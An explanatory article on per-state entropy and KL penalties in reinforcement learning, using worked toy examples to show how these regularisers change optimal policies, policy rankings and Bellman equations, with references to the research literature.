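# Per-state policy penalties in reinforcement learning: how entropy and KL regularisation change the objective

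## What a per-state policy penalty is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Many of these algorithms also subtract a penalty at each step. The penalty depends on the probabilities the agent assigned to all the actions available at that step, including those it didn't take.

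This practice is called regularisation. Its two usual forms are an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability over several actions, and a KL penalty, which discourages departures from a reference behaviour. People often add such a term to help learning. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives exploration as the common reason and treats the regularised problem as an approximation to the original one. But the term also changes which behaviour is best and how the others rank, whether or not this is intended.

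### Policies, runs and returns

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s') and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) groups the states, actions, transitions and starting distribution into an environment, which determines which policies are possible. It groups the reward function and discount factor into an objective, which ranks those policies. A penalty on policies is part of the objective, so it changes the ranking without changing the environment.

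A warehouse robot starts at a fork. The main aisle leads to the loading dock and gives a reward of 1. The side aisle leads back to the fork and gives a reward of 0. At the dock, the robot's only action is to wait, which it does forever with a reward of 0.

A policy π assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. It is stationary if that distribution depends only on the current state. For the robot, a stationary policy is specified by one number, the probability of taking the main aisle. We will compare the 90/10 policy, which takes the main aisle with probability 0.9, with the 50/50 policy, which takes it with probability 0.5.

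A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as fork, side aisle, fork, main aisle, dock, and then waiting. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a run straight to the dock has a return of 1, a run with one detour 0.9, and a run with two detours 0.81. A policy's expected return is the average over all possible runs, which is 0.989 for the 90/10 policy and 0.909 for the 50/50 policy.

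The same figures also follow from the policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected number of times the policy makes each transition, with the same discounting. The robot's discounted number of visits to the fork is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability of taking the main aisle. This is 1.099 under the 90/10 policy and 1.818 under the 50/50 policy, which sends the robot into the dead end more often. Multiplying by p gives the discounted number of trips down the main aisle, which equals the expected return because each trip has a reward of 1. In general, an ordinary reward objective multiplies each entry of the occupancy measure by a fixed number and adds up the products.

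### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The sum runs over the actions available in state s, and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one action is certain. It is highest when all actions are equally likely, and then equals the logarithm of the number of actions. The 90/10 policy at the fork has entropy −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and the 50/50 policy has entropy log 2 = 0.693.

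The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far a policy is from a reference policy π_ref:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

The divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under π_ref. With the 50/50 policy as the reference, the 90/10 policy has a divergence of 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. The order of the arguments matters, since swapping them gives 0.511.

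### The regularised objective

The general objective is

J(π) = E[Σ γ^t (R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) − Ω(π(·|s_t)))]

where the regulariser Ω is a function that turns the action distribution at a state into a single number. An entropy bonus sets Ω = −αH, and a KL penalty sets Ω = β KL(π‖π_ref). The coefficients α and β fix how much reward a unit of entropy or divergence is worth. Ω always carries a minus sign in the objective, so an entropy bonus appears as the subtraction of a negative number. Papers differ in their signs and letters, which is a common source of confusion when one compares them.

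*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the KL version as a model of planning and calls the penalty a control cost. The agent has a default way of moving and is penalised for departing from it. The problem reduces to the ordinary one as the penalty's coefficient shrinks to zero, and only the penalty matters as the coefficient grows without limit.

A reference policy's action probabilities usually differ between states, so a KL penalty strictly needs a separate function Ω_s for each state. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines the penalty this way. Subramani and colleagues use one function for all states, which covers the entropy bonus but not a KL penalty whose reference varies with the state.

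The objective can also take a form without trajectories. Let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and r_π(s) the average reward that the policy earns there per visit. Then

J(π) = Σ d(s) (r_π(s) − Ω(π(·|s)))

with the sum over states. A policy can therefore lower its total penalty in two ways, by changing its probabilities at a state or by going to that state less often. Here are both at work for the robot, with α and β set to 0.1 and the 50/50 policy as the reference:

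| | 90/10 policy | 50/50 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted visits to the fork | 1.099 | 1.818 |
| Expected return | 0.989 | 0.909 |
| Entropy at the fork | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| KL from the reference at the fork | 0.368 | 0 |
| Regularised value with the entropy bonus | 1.025 | 1.035 |
| Regularised value with the KL penalty | 0.949 | 0.909 |

The 50/50 policy ranks first under the entropy bonus, but the 90/10 policy ranks first under the KL penalty. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) note in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that an entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution differ at each state only by a constant, the logarithm of the number of actions. If every state offers equally many actions and runs never end, this constant adds the same amount to every policy and doesn't change the ranking. But the robot has two actions at the fork and one at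 the dock. Each extra visit to the fork is another chance to collect an entropy bonus, so a policy can collect more in total by returning there more often.

Geist and colleagues write that when we regularise, "we change the problem at hand", and they bound the change. If Ω always lies between L and U, then the policy that is best under the regularised objective has an ordinary expected return at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) below the best attainable. For the robot with the entropy bonus at 0.1, the bound is 0.069/0.1, or about 0.69, which is weak when the best return is 1. The bound shrinks in proportion to the coefficient. The theorem also covers only the optimal policy under the regularised objective. Subramani and colleagues compare objectives by their policy orderings, which rank all policies. They argue that training often stops short of the optimum, and that an objective then guides it better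 if the whole ranking is right.

### What one run leaves out

Geist and colleagues also point out that the regularised value of a policy equals its ordinary value for the reward r_π − Ω(π). *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* uses stronger wording, describing regularised problems as ordinary ones with a modified reward. The identity is correct but easy to misread. A Markov reward is a table of numbers that can be fixed before choosing a policy, whereas the modified reward depends on the policy, so each policy has its own table.

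If two robots leave the fork, one following the 90/10 policy and the other the 50/50 policy, and both happen to take the main aisle, their logs are identical: fork, main aisle, dock. Either log, together with the reward table, gives a return of 1. With β = 1 and the 50/50 policy again as the reference, the first robot's penalty at the fork is 0.368, which leaves 0.632, while the second robot has no penalty and keeps the full 1. The logs don't show this difference because the penalty depends on the probabilities each policy gives to both aisles. The first robot's penalty for that visit would still have been 0.368 if it had taken the side aisle.

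The entropy at a state depends on the probabilities of all the actions, including those the robot doesn't take. This is harder to see with only two actions, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. With a third aisle at the fork, one policy might take the main aisle with probability 0.9, a side aisle with probability 0.1, and never the new one. Another might also take the main aisle with probability 0.9 but each of the other two with probability 0.05. A robot that goes down the main aisle does so with the same probability under both policies, but the entropies at the fork are 0.325 and 0.394 because the policies divide the remaining probability differently between the aisles it didn't enter.

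The penalty still depends on the policy when it is estimated from single actions. KL divergence is an average over actions, so a program can estimate it from the drawn action alone, using the term log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). For the 90/10 policy in the two-aisle warehouse, the term is 0.588 when the robot takes the main aisle and −1.609 when it takes the side aisle, and these average out to 0.368 under the policy's probabilities. These per-action values look much like rewards, but the 50/50 policy gets 0 for the same move down the main aisle. Computing the term requires the policy's own probability for the action, which the log does not contain.

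However, if a robot returned to the same fork forever, we could work out its probabilities from an endless log by counting how often it took each aisle. A run that passes the fork once or twice is too short for this, and in most problems of practical size an agent rarely sees exactly the same state many times.

The separation matters because a per-state penalty can rank policies in ways that no trajectory objective can. A trajectory objective, E[f(trajectory)], assigns each run a fixed score and averages the scores over the runs that the policy produces. A per-state penalty scores the policy's distributions themselves, and no choice of f can reproduce some of the resulting rankings. *A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (Suttle, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the regulariser similarly, as placing a value on the action distributions that make up a policy so that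 a user can prefer some policies to others.

### Where the idea came from

By 1991, researchers had added entropy terms to policy-gradient learning, which adjusts action probabilities directly to raise expected reward. In *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Williams and Peng (1991) tested variants of the REINFORCE algorithm on finding the highest or lowest points of fixed functions. A variant that also maximised entropy did especially well on hierarchically organised problems.

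KL control came out of control theory in the 2000s. *Well-Posed KL-Regularized Control via Wasserstein and Kalman-Wasserstein KL Divergences* (2026) traces one form to Kappen (2005), who worked with whole paths, and another to Todorov (2006, 2009), who placed a divergence penalty at each stage. In both, the reference is how the system would behave without control. Part of the appeal was computational. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) recounts how several groups independently found that, for a restricted class of problems, the equation for the best attainable value becomes linear and has a closed-form solution.

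Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, but many rewards and policies can fit the same observations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this ambiguity by choosing the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those matching the data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues fitted it to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The method uses the entropy of whole paths, but in a deterministic environment without discounting, this equals the expected sum of the entropies at the states along the path, so the method is closely related to the per-state bonus.

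By the 2010s, many algorithms included an entropy or KL term, each with its own derivation. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) brought several of them under one framework for the average-reward setting, where the regulariser is the entropy at each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin gave the general discounted formulation in 2019. They subtract a regulariser Ω(π(·|s)) at every state and require only that Ω be strongly convex, which guarantees a single best distribution at each state. Negative entropy and KL divergence from a fixed reference both satisfy this condition. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) keeps the same condition and describes the result as a standard Markov decision process with an added "regularization cost" at each stage.

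## One choice between two actions

The warehouse robot's total penalty depended partly on how often it came back to the fork. With a single choice, we can look only at how the penalty changes the action distribution. There is one state, where action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, and the run ends after one step. A policy is again one number, the probability π(A). Without a penalty, this number is also the policy's expected return, so the best policy always takes A.

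### The best policy under an entropy bonus

With an entropy bonus, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a)

where r(a) is the reward of action a. We want the π that maximises this while its probabilities sum to 1. The standard method adds the constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

L = Σ π(a) r(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a) + λ(Σ π(a) − 1)

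Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

r(a) − α(log π(a) + 1) + λ = 0

So log π(a) equals r(a)/α plus a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

π*(a) = exp(r(a)/α)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(a)/α)

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and in machine learning its usual name is softmax. To find its value, note that log π*(a) = r(a)/α − log Z, so r(a) − α log π*(a) is α log Z for every action. Averaging over the actions gives

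J(π*) = α log Σ exp(r(a)/α)

At α = 0.5, exp(r(a)/α) is 7.389 for A and 1 for B. The best policy takes A with probability 7.389/8.389 = 0.881, and its value is 0.5 log 8.389 = 1.063. Always taking A scores 1, and the even mixture scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.847. Compared with always taking A, the best policy has about 0.12 less expected reward but gains an entropy bonus of about 0.18.

The quantity r(a) − α log π*(a) is 1.063 for both actions. B's reward is lower by 1, but its lower probability makes −α log π*(a) larger by 1. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) describes a many-step version of this equality, under which a policy and a value function are both optimal if they satisfy it for every state and action.

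There is also a proof without calculus. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give it for a KL penalty, and for the entropy bonus it becomes

J(π) = α log Z − α KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. Every other policy falls short of the best value by α times its divergence from π*, so the identity ranks those policies too. Always taking A has a divergence of 0.127 and loses 0.063, while the even mixture has a divergence of 0.434 and loses 0.217. For a single choice, then, maximising the regularised objective means minimising the divergence from one target distribution.

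### The same choice with a KL penalty

Now suppose the reference policy takes A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9, and set β = 0.5. The derivation is the same except that log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) replaces log π(a). The result is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)

and the value is β log Z. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this optimum as the base policy, exponentially tilted by the reward. In the example, the products are 0.739 for A and 0.9 for B. The best policy takes A with probability 0.739/1.639 = 0.451, and its value is 0.5 log 1.639 = 0.247.

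The reward multiplies the odds of A against B by 7.389 under both penalties. With the entropy bonus, the odds rise from even to about 7.4 to 1. With the KL penalty, they start at 1 to 9, so A ends up slightly less likely than B.

Always taking A now incurs a penalty of 0.5 log 10 = 1.151, which leaves a score of −0.151. The reference policy has no penalty and scores 0.1, so it ranks above a policy with ten times its expected reward. Always taking B gives no reward but also scores higher than always taking A, at −0.053. The even mixture scores 0.245, almost as much as the best policy. Always taking A would rank above the reference policy only if β were below 0.39.

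Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered this exponential form, which was already known from KL control and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

### The part of the penalty that is an ordinary reward

Expanding the logarithm of the ratio splits the KL penalty in two:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = −β Σ π(a) log π(a) + β Σ π(a) log π_ref(a)
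= βH(π) + β Σ π(a) log π_ref(a)

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same expansion for the probabilities of whole trajectories. The first part is an entropy bonus with coefficient β. The second is a sum of the probabilities weighted by fixed numbers, which is the same form as an expected reward. A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π_ref(a) for each action.

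In the example, this extra reward changes A's reward from 1 to −0.151 and B's from 0 to −0.053. B's reward is now slightly higher than A's, so the best policy takes A less than half the time. Applying the softmax formula to these adjusted rewards again gives A a probability of 0.451.

A designer could write the adjusted rewards into the reward table before choosing any policy, but no reward table can reproduce the entropy bonus. Any table that gives x for A and y for B scores a policy as π(A)x + π(B)y. This is linear in π(A), so no mixture can score higher than both deterministic policies. With the entropy bonus at α = 0.5, however, the best mixture scores 1.063, while the two deterministic policies score 1 and 0. A trajectory objective can't reproduce the bonus either, because a run here is a single action and the objective would again assign one number to A and one to B.

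Giving both actions a reward of 1.063 would match the score of one policy, the mixture with π(A) = 0.881, but every other policy would also score 1.063, so the ranking would disappear.

### Actions the reference never takes

If the reference policy never takes A, the extra reward β log π_ref(A) is minus infinity, so only the policy that always takes B has a finite score. The formula covers every action only if the reference policy has full support, meaning it gives every action a positive probability.

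*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference has full support, so does the optimum, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few actions. The theorem holds for the exact optimum, but a positive probability can be negligible. If the reference takes A once in a million choices, the optimum at β = 0.5 takes it about seven times in a million. Raising A's probability to one half would require β = 0.072. With an even reference and β = 0.05, B's probability is about two in a billion.

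*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that a weak KL penalty can drive a policy towards collapse if the learner can't represent the exact optimum. We can see how by splitting A into two actions, A1 and A2, which both have a reward of 1 and whose reference probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02. Because their rewards are equal, the exact optimum keeps their probabilities in the ratio 4 to 1 at every β.

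Suppose, however, that the learner can represent only two policies. The first always takes A1. The second keeps the 4 to 1 ratio but takes B by mistake 1% of the time. Their divergences from the reference are 2.526 and 2.225. Always taking A1 yields 0.01 more reward, but its penalty is 0.301β larger, so it ranks first when β is below 0.033, despite losing all variety. The paper presents the general effect as a qualitative prediction, and the size of the effect must depend on which policies a real learner can represent.

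### The convex conjugate

The value α log Σ exp(r(a)/α) is a smoothed version of the largest reward. In the example it is 1.063 where the true maximum is 1. Every regulariser has its own smoothed maximum, which mathematicians call its convex conjugate or Legendre–Fenchel transform:

Ω*(Q) = max over π of {Σ π(a) Q(a) − Ω(π)}

Q gives one number for each action. Here that number is the reward, and in longer problems it also includes the value of what follows the action.

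Geist and colleagues base their theory on this smoothed maximum. Its gradient is the optimal policy, so a small increase in Q(A) raises it by π*(A) times that increase. With the entropy bonus at 0.5, adding 0.01 to A's reward adds about 0.0088 to the value. Adding the same amount to both rewards adds that amount to the value and leaves the policy unchanged.

If Ω lies between L and U, then the smoothed maximum Ω*(Q) lies between max Q − U and max Q − L. For the entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.5, Ω lies between −0.347 and 0, so the smoothed maximum is between 1 and 1.347. For the KL penalty, Ω lies between 0 and 1.151, so the smoothed maximum is between −0.151 and 1. An entropy bonus can therefore raise the value above the best available reward, but a KL penalty cannot. With a uniform reference policy, the KL version takes the logarithm of the average of the exponentials instead of their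 sum. This operation is called mellowmax, and it gives 0.717 in the example.

Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, use these smoothed maxima to plan in games. They point out that taking the conjugate twice returns the original regulariser, so knowing the smoothed maximum for every Q is enough to recover the penalty. Their KL regulariser measures divergence from the policy before the latest update, so the reference policy changes during learning.

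Smoothing also changes how the policy responds to small differences in reward. Suppose A and B have equal rewards, and then A's reward rises by 0.1. Without a penalty, the best policy jumps to always taking A. With an entropy bonus, π(A) rises from 0.5 to 0.550 at α = 0.5, and to 0.881 at α = 0.05. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Xi, Garcia and Momčilović, 2025) shows that, in general, the policy changes at a rate of at most a constant divided by the coefficient.

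*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) uses the uniqueness of the regularised optimum to infer rewards from behaviour. Without a penalty, every policy is optimal when the two rewards are equal, so equal rewards could explain anything an expert does. With an entropy bonus of known strength α, the policy determines the reward of A minus the reward of B, which is α log(π(A)/π(B)). At α = 0.5, a policy with π(A) = 0.881 implies a difference of 1, as in the example. Adding the same constant to both rewards would not change the policy, so their absolute values remain unknown.

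### Penalties that allow zero probabilities

The entropy bonus never lets B's probability reach zero. A penalty on the squared probabilities can:

Ω(π) = (α/2)‖π‖² = (α/2) Σ π(a)²

With two actions, the slope of the objective in π(A) is 1 − α(2π(A) − 1), which is zero at π(A) = 1/2 + 1/(2α). At α = 2, the best policy takes A with probability 0.75. At α = 0.5, the formula gives 1.5, so the slope is positive all the way up to π(A) = 1 and the best policy always takes A. The best policy gives B some probability only if α is above 1.

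The two penalties behave differently when a probability is near zero. Moving a probability of 0.001 to B from a policy that always takes A lowers the expected reward by 0.001. At α = 0.5, the move raises the entropy bonus by about 0.0040, which more than offsets the lost reward, but it lowers the squared penalty by only about 0.0005, which is too little to offset it. Entropy's slope grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so with the entropy bonus a small enough first step towards B always improves the objective. The slope of the squared norm stays finite. *Entropy-Generated Attention Beyond Softmax and Entmax* (2026) derives the same contrast for attention, the mechanism by which language models weight different parts of their input.

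Up to a constant, the squared norm is a case of Tsallis entropy, a family of measures with an index q:

S_q(π) = (1 − Σ π(a)^q)/(q − 1)

As q approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. Half its value at q = 2 is (1 − Σ π(a)²)/2, and a bonus of α times this amount differs from the squared penalty only by α/2, the same for every policy. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, proposed this bonus for reinforcement learning. For a single choice, their optimal policy is

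π*(a) = max(r(a)/α − τ, 0)

where the threshold τ makes the probabilities sum to 1. At α = 2 the threshold is −0.25, which gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. At α = 0.5 it is 1, and B falls below it. Such a policy is called sparse when it gives some actions no probability at all.

According to *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), increasing q changes the policy from dense to sparse and, at large values, to nearly greedy, taking only the best action. This happens at large q because S_q never exceeds 1/(q − 1), so the bonus vanishes as q grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes the same change for attention weights, from softmax to the sparse q = 2 solution. Most values of q are less convenient to compute with. Jeon and colleagues knew of closed-form relations between policy and value only for q equal to 1, 2 and infinity.

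The main argument for sparse policies concerns problems with many actions. If B is replaced by 99 actions that each have a reward of 0, then with the entropy bonus at 0.5 each is still only 0.135 times as likely as A, but together they reduce A's probability to 0.069. With the squared norm at 0.5, A still has a probability of 1. This comparison slightly favours the squared norm, because a coefficient of 0.5 is a weaker penalty there. But at α = 2, where the squared norm also gives every action some probability, A has a probability of 0.505 under the squared norm and only 0.016 under the entropy bonus.

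Nachum and colleagues compare general bounds on the reward lost, which for a single choice among k actions are α log k with the entropy bonus and α(k − 1)/(2k) with the q = 2 bonus. The first bound grows without limit as k increases, while the second stays below α/2. In their experiments, the sparse method did better than the softmax method, especially when there were many actions, although its equations are somewhat harder to solve. Lee and colleagues also found that the sparse method's advantage grew as they divided a continuous range of actions more finely.

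Lee and colleagues add that a sparse policy can still keep several good actions in use, such as equally good routes for a self-driving car. The drawback is weaker exploration, because an agent that gives an action zero probability collects no new evidence about it, even if its estimate of the action's reward is wrong.

### Small and large coefficients

The table gives the optimal probability of A for several values of the coefficient (α or β), with the same KL reference as before.

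| Coefficient | Entropy bonus | KL penalty | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.451 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.232 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.155 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.109 | 0.55 |

These coefficients have meaning only relative to the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the coefficient, so rescaling the rewards can remove the coefficient, as Schulman and colleagues note.

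As the coefficient grows, the entropy bonus and the squared norm push the policy towards the even mixture, and the KL penalty pushes it towards the reference. The value under the KL penalty falls towards the reference policy's expected reward of 0.1. The value under the entropy bonus grows without limit because it includes α times an entropy close to 0.693.

As the coefficient α shrinks to zero, the smoothed maximum becomes the ordinary maximum. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) derives this limit for the entropy term, which it writes with the opposite sign. The squared norm already reaches the unpenalised optimum at α = 1, but the entropy and KL penalties only approach it. The KL limit also requires the reference policy to give the best action some probability.

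When two actions share the highest reward, any positive penalty coefficient, however small, determines how the policy divides probability between them. The entropy bonus and the squared norm divide it evenly. The KL penalty divides it in the reference's proportions, so the probabilities of A1 and A2 approach 0.8 and 0.2 as the coefficient approaches zero. At a coefficient of exactly zero, every division between them is equally good.

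## A choice whose penalties come later

A run with a single choice ends as soon as the agent acts. When more choices follow, an action also leads to states with their own penalties or bonuses, and these affect which action is best now.

Suppose an agent starts in a state with two actions, Left and Right. Left leads to a state with one action, which gives a reward of 1. Right leads to a state with four actions, each of which gives a reward of 0.8. The run then ends, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Without a penalty, the best policy always goes Left.

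With an entropy bonus, we can solve the problem by working backwards from the last step. The state after Left has only one action, so its entropy is zero and its value is 1. In the state after Right, the four rewards are equal, so the best policy takes each action with probability 1/4 and collects a bonus of α log 4, which makes the state's value 0.8 + α log 4. The first choice is now a one-step choice between these two values. Right has the higher value when α exceeds 0.2/log 4, or about 0.144. At α = 0.5, Right is worth 1.493 and the softmax formula gives it a probability of 0.73, even though it leads to less reward.

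### The regularised Bellman equations

The same method works for longer problems. Let v_π(s) be the regularised value of a policy π from state s onwards. We can split this total into the first step and everything after it. What comes after is a total of the same kind, starting from the next state s' and multiplied by γ. This gives

v_π(s) = Σ π(a|s) q_π(s, a) − Ω(π(·|s))
q_π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ v_π(s')]

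where the expectation is over the next state. This is the regularised Bellman equation for a fixed policy. The number q_π(s, a) includes all later penalties but not the one at s, which is the same whichever action the agent draws.

For the best policy, we choose the distribution at each state that maximises the right-hand side:

V(s) = max over π(·|s) of {Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − Ω(π(·|s))}
Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ V(s')]

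Each state is now a one-step problem with Q(s, a) in place of the reward, so the one-step solutions carry over. With an entropy bonus, they are

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)
π*(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

The first line is the soft Bellman equation. A KL penalty replaces α with β and multiplies each exponential by π_ref(a|s).

This works because the objective adds up penalties that each depend on the action distribution at one state. Changing the action probabilities at one state can change how often the agent visits another, but not the penalty per visit there. V(s') therefore summarises everything after s' that matters for the current choice, however the agent reached s'. A penalty on the overall distribution of visited states doesn't split up this way, so it has no such equation.

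The Left/Right problem has a last step to start from, but the warehouse robot can return to its fork any number of times. We can instead guess the fork's value, put the guess into the right-hand side, and repeat. With the entropy bonus at α = 0.1, the update is

V ← 0.1 log(exp(1/0.1) + exp(0.9V/0.1))

Starting from 0, it gives 1.000, 1.031, 1.040 and 1.042, and settles at 1.043. The best policy takes the main aisle with probability 0.648. Its value is slightly higher than that of the 50/50 policy (1.035) or the 90/10 policy (1.025).

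To see why the guesses converge, take two guesses that differ by at most c at every state. A guess enters the update only through γV(s'), so the Q-values differ by at most γc. For a fixed policy, the update averages these Q-values and subtracts the same penalty, so the results also differ by at most γc. The same bound holds for the smoothed maximum, because it never falls when a Q-value rises, and adding γc to every Q-value raises it by exactly γc.

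Such an update is called a γ-contraction. It has exactly one solution, and each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to below 1% of its starting size. The robot's error shrinks faster because only the side aisle leads back to the fork. Near the solution, each round multiplies the error by about 0.32.

Geist and colleagues proved the contraction property for strongly convex regularisers in general, so the standard dynamic-programming algorithms still work with a smoothed maximum. They also derived a policy gradient and analysed how approximation errors build up. According to Suttle and colleagues, that work didn't include a proof that algorithms which learn from random samples converge. Suttle and colleagues proved convergence for an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and an estimate of its values together. Their guarantee is weaker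 than the exact theory's, because the estimated values can be biased and the policy may settle on a suboptimal one.

Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues extended the exact theory for the KL penalty to continuous states and actions in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They proved that exactly one policy is optimal at each positive coefficient, and that this policy doesn't depend on where the run starts.

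### When the equation becomes linear

The soft Bellman equation is nonlinear in V, but a change of variable makes it linear in the restricted class of problems that Todorov studied. In these problems the agent controls the probabilities of the next states directly, the reward r(s) depends only on the current state, and there is no discounting. Setting z(s) = exp(V(s)/β) turns the KL version into

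z(s) = exp(r(s)/β) Σ π_ref(s'|s) z(s')

where π_ref(s'|s) is the reference probability of moving to s'. Standard linear algebra can then solve for all the values at once, even when states lead back to each other.

The Left/Right problem fits this form. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference, z is exp(1/0.5) = 7.389 after Left and exp(0.8/0.5) = 4.953 after Right. At the starting state, z is the average of the two, 6.171, so the state's value is 0.5 log 6.171 = 0.910.

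Discounting would replace z(s') with z(s')^γ, which would make the equation nonlinear. Random transitions outside the agent's control also make it nonlinear, because the equation then averages V over those transitions before taking the exponential.

### Why the number of actions matters

Under this KL penalty, the agent goes Right with probability 0.40, compared with 0.73 under the entropy bonus at the same coefficient. The difference comes from the state after Right, where the reference policy takes the four actions equally often. An agent that does the same incurs no KL penalty there, so the state is worth 0.8. The entropy bonus adds 0.5 log 4 = 0.693 for the same behaviour, even though all four actions lead to the same reward.

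In a deterministic problem without discounting, the best policy under an entropy bonus gives each whole run a probability proportional to its weight, exp(return/α). At α = 0.5, the run through Left has probability 0.272 and each of the four runs through Right has 0.182. Left is the most likely single run, but the four runs through Right have a total probability of 0.728. A KL penalty also multiplies each run's weight by its probability under the reference policy, which is 1/2 for Left and 1/8 for each run through Right.

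A KL penalty towards the uniform policy can still depend on how the designer lists the actions. If we move the four Right actions into the starting state, beside Left, the uniform reference gives Left a probability of 1/5. The agent's total probability of choosing a Right action is again 0.73. A reference that gives 1/2 to Left and 1/8 to each Right action brings that total back to 0.40.

The number of actions also matters when they aren't equivalent. If only one of the four actions after Right gave 0.8 and the others gave 0, the state would be worth 0.34 under the KL penalty, because choosing the good action reliably would require a policy far from the uniform reference.

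### Why an entropy bonus can reward longer episodes

Just as the warehouse robot can collect more entropy bonus by returning to its fork, an agent can collect more by delaying the end of a run. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, show this with a state that has one exit and n other actions that lead straight back to it. Every action has the same reward r, and there is no discounting. Setting z = exp(V/α), the soft Bellman equation is

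z = exp(r/α)(nz + 1)

Solving it gives an exit probability of 1 − n exp(r/α) at each step.

With r = −1 and α = 0.5, an agent with one loop leaves after 1.2 steps on average. The average rises to 2.2 steps with four loops and 19 with seven. With eight, the formula gives a negative probability and the equation has no finite solution. An agent that stays forever and chooses evenly among the eight loops gains an entropy bonus of 0.5 log 8 = 1.04 per step, which more than offsets the reward of −1, so its total grows without limit.

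A KL penalty is never negative, so subtracting it can't turn a negative reward into a positive one. With eight loops, β = 0.5 and a uniform reference, the agent leaves after 1.14 steps on average.

Discounting keeps the total finite but doesn't remove the incentive to loop. At γ = 0.99, looping forever in the eight-loop problem is worth about 4, while leaving at once is worth −1.

### Making the bonus independent of the action space

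Mohammadpour and colleagues argue that the best regularised policy shouldn't depend on how many actions a state offers or on the units used to describe those actions. They measure a regulariser's strength at a state by its range, its highest possible value minus its lowest. For entropy, the range is log|A(s)|, where |A(s)| is the number of actions in state s. They prove that the range grows with the number of actions for a broad class of regularisers. This class includes Tsallis entropy, but its range levels off. In the Left/Right problem at α = 0.5, the Tsallis bonus with q = 2 adds only 0.19 to the state after Right, not quite enough to make up for the lower reward.

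They divide the regulariser by its range, so the coefficient of the entropy bonus becomes α/log|A(s)| and the largest possible bonus is α at every state with more than one action. At α = 0.5, the state after Right has value 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, whether it has four equivalent actions or four hundred, and the agent goes Right with probability 0.60.

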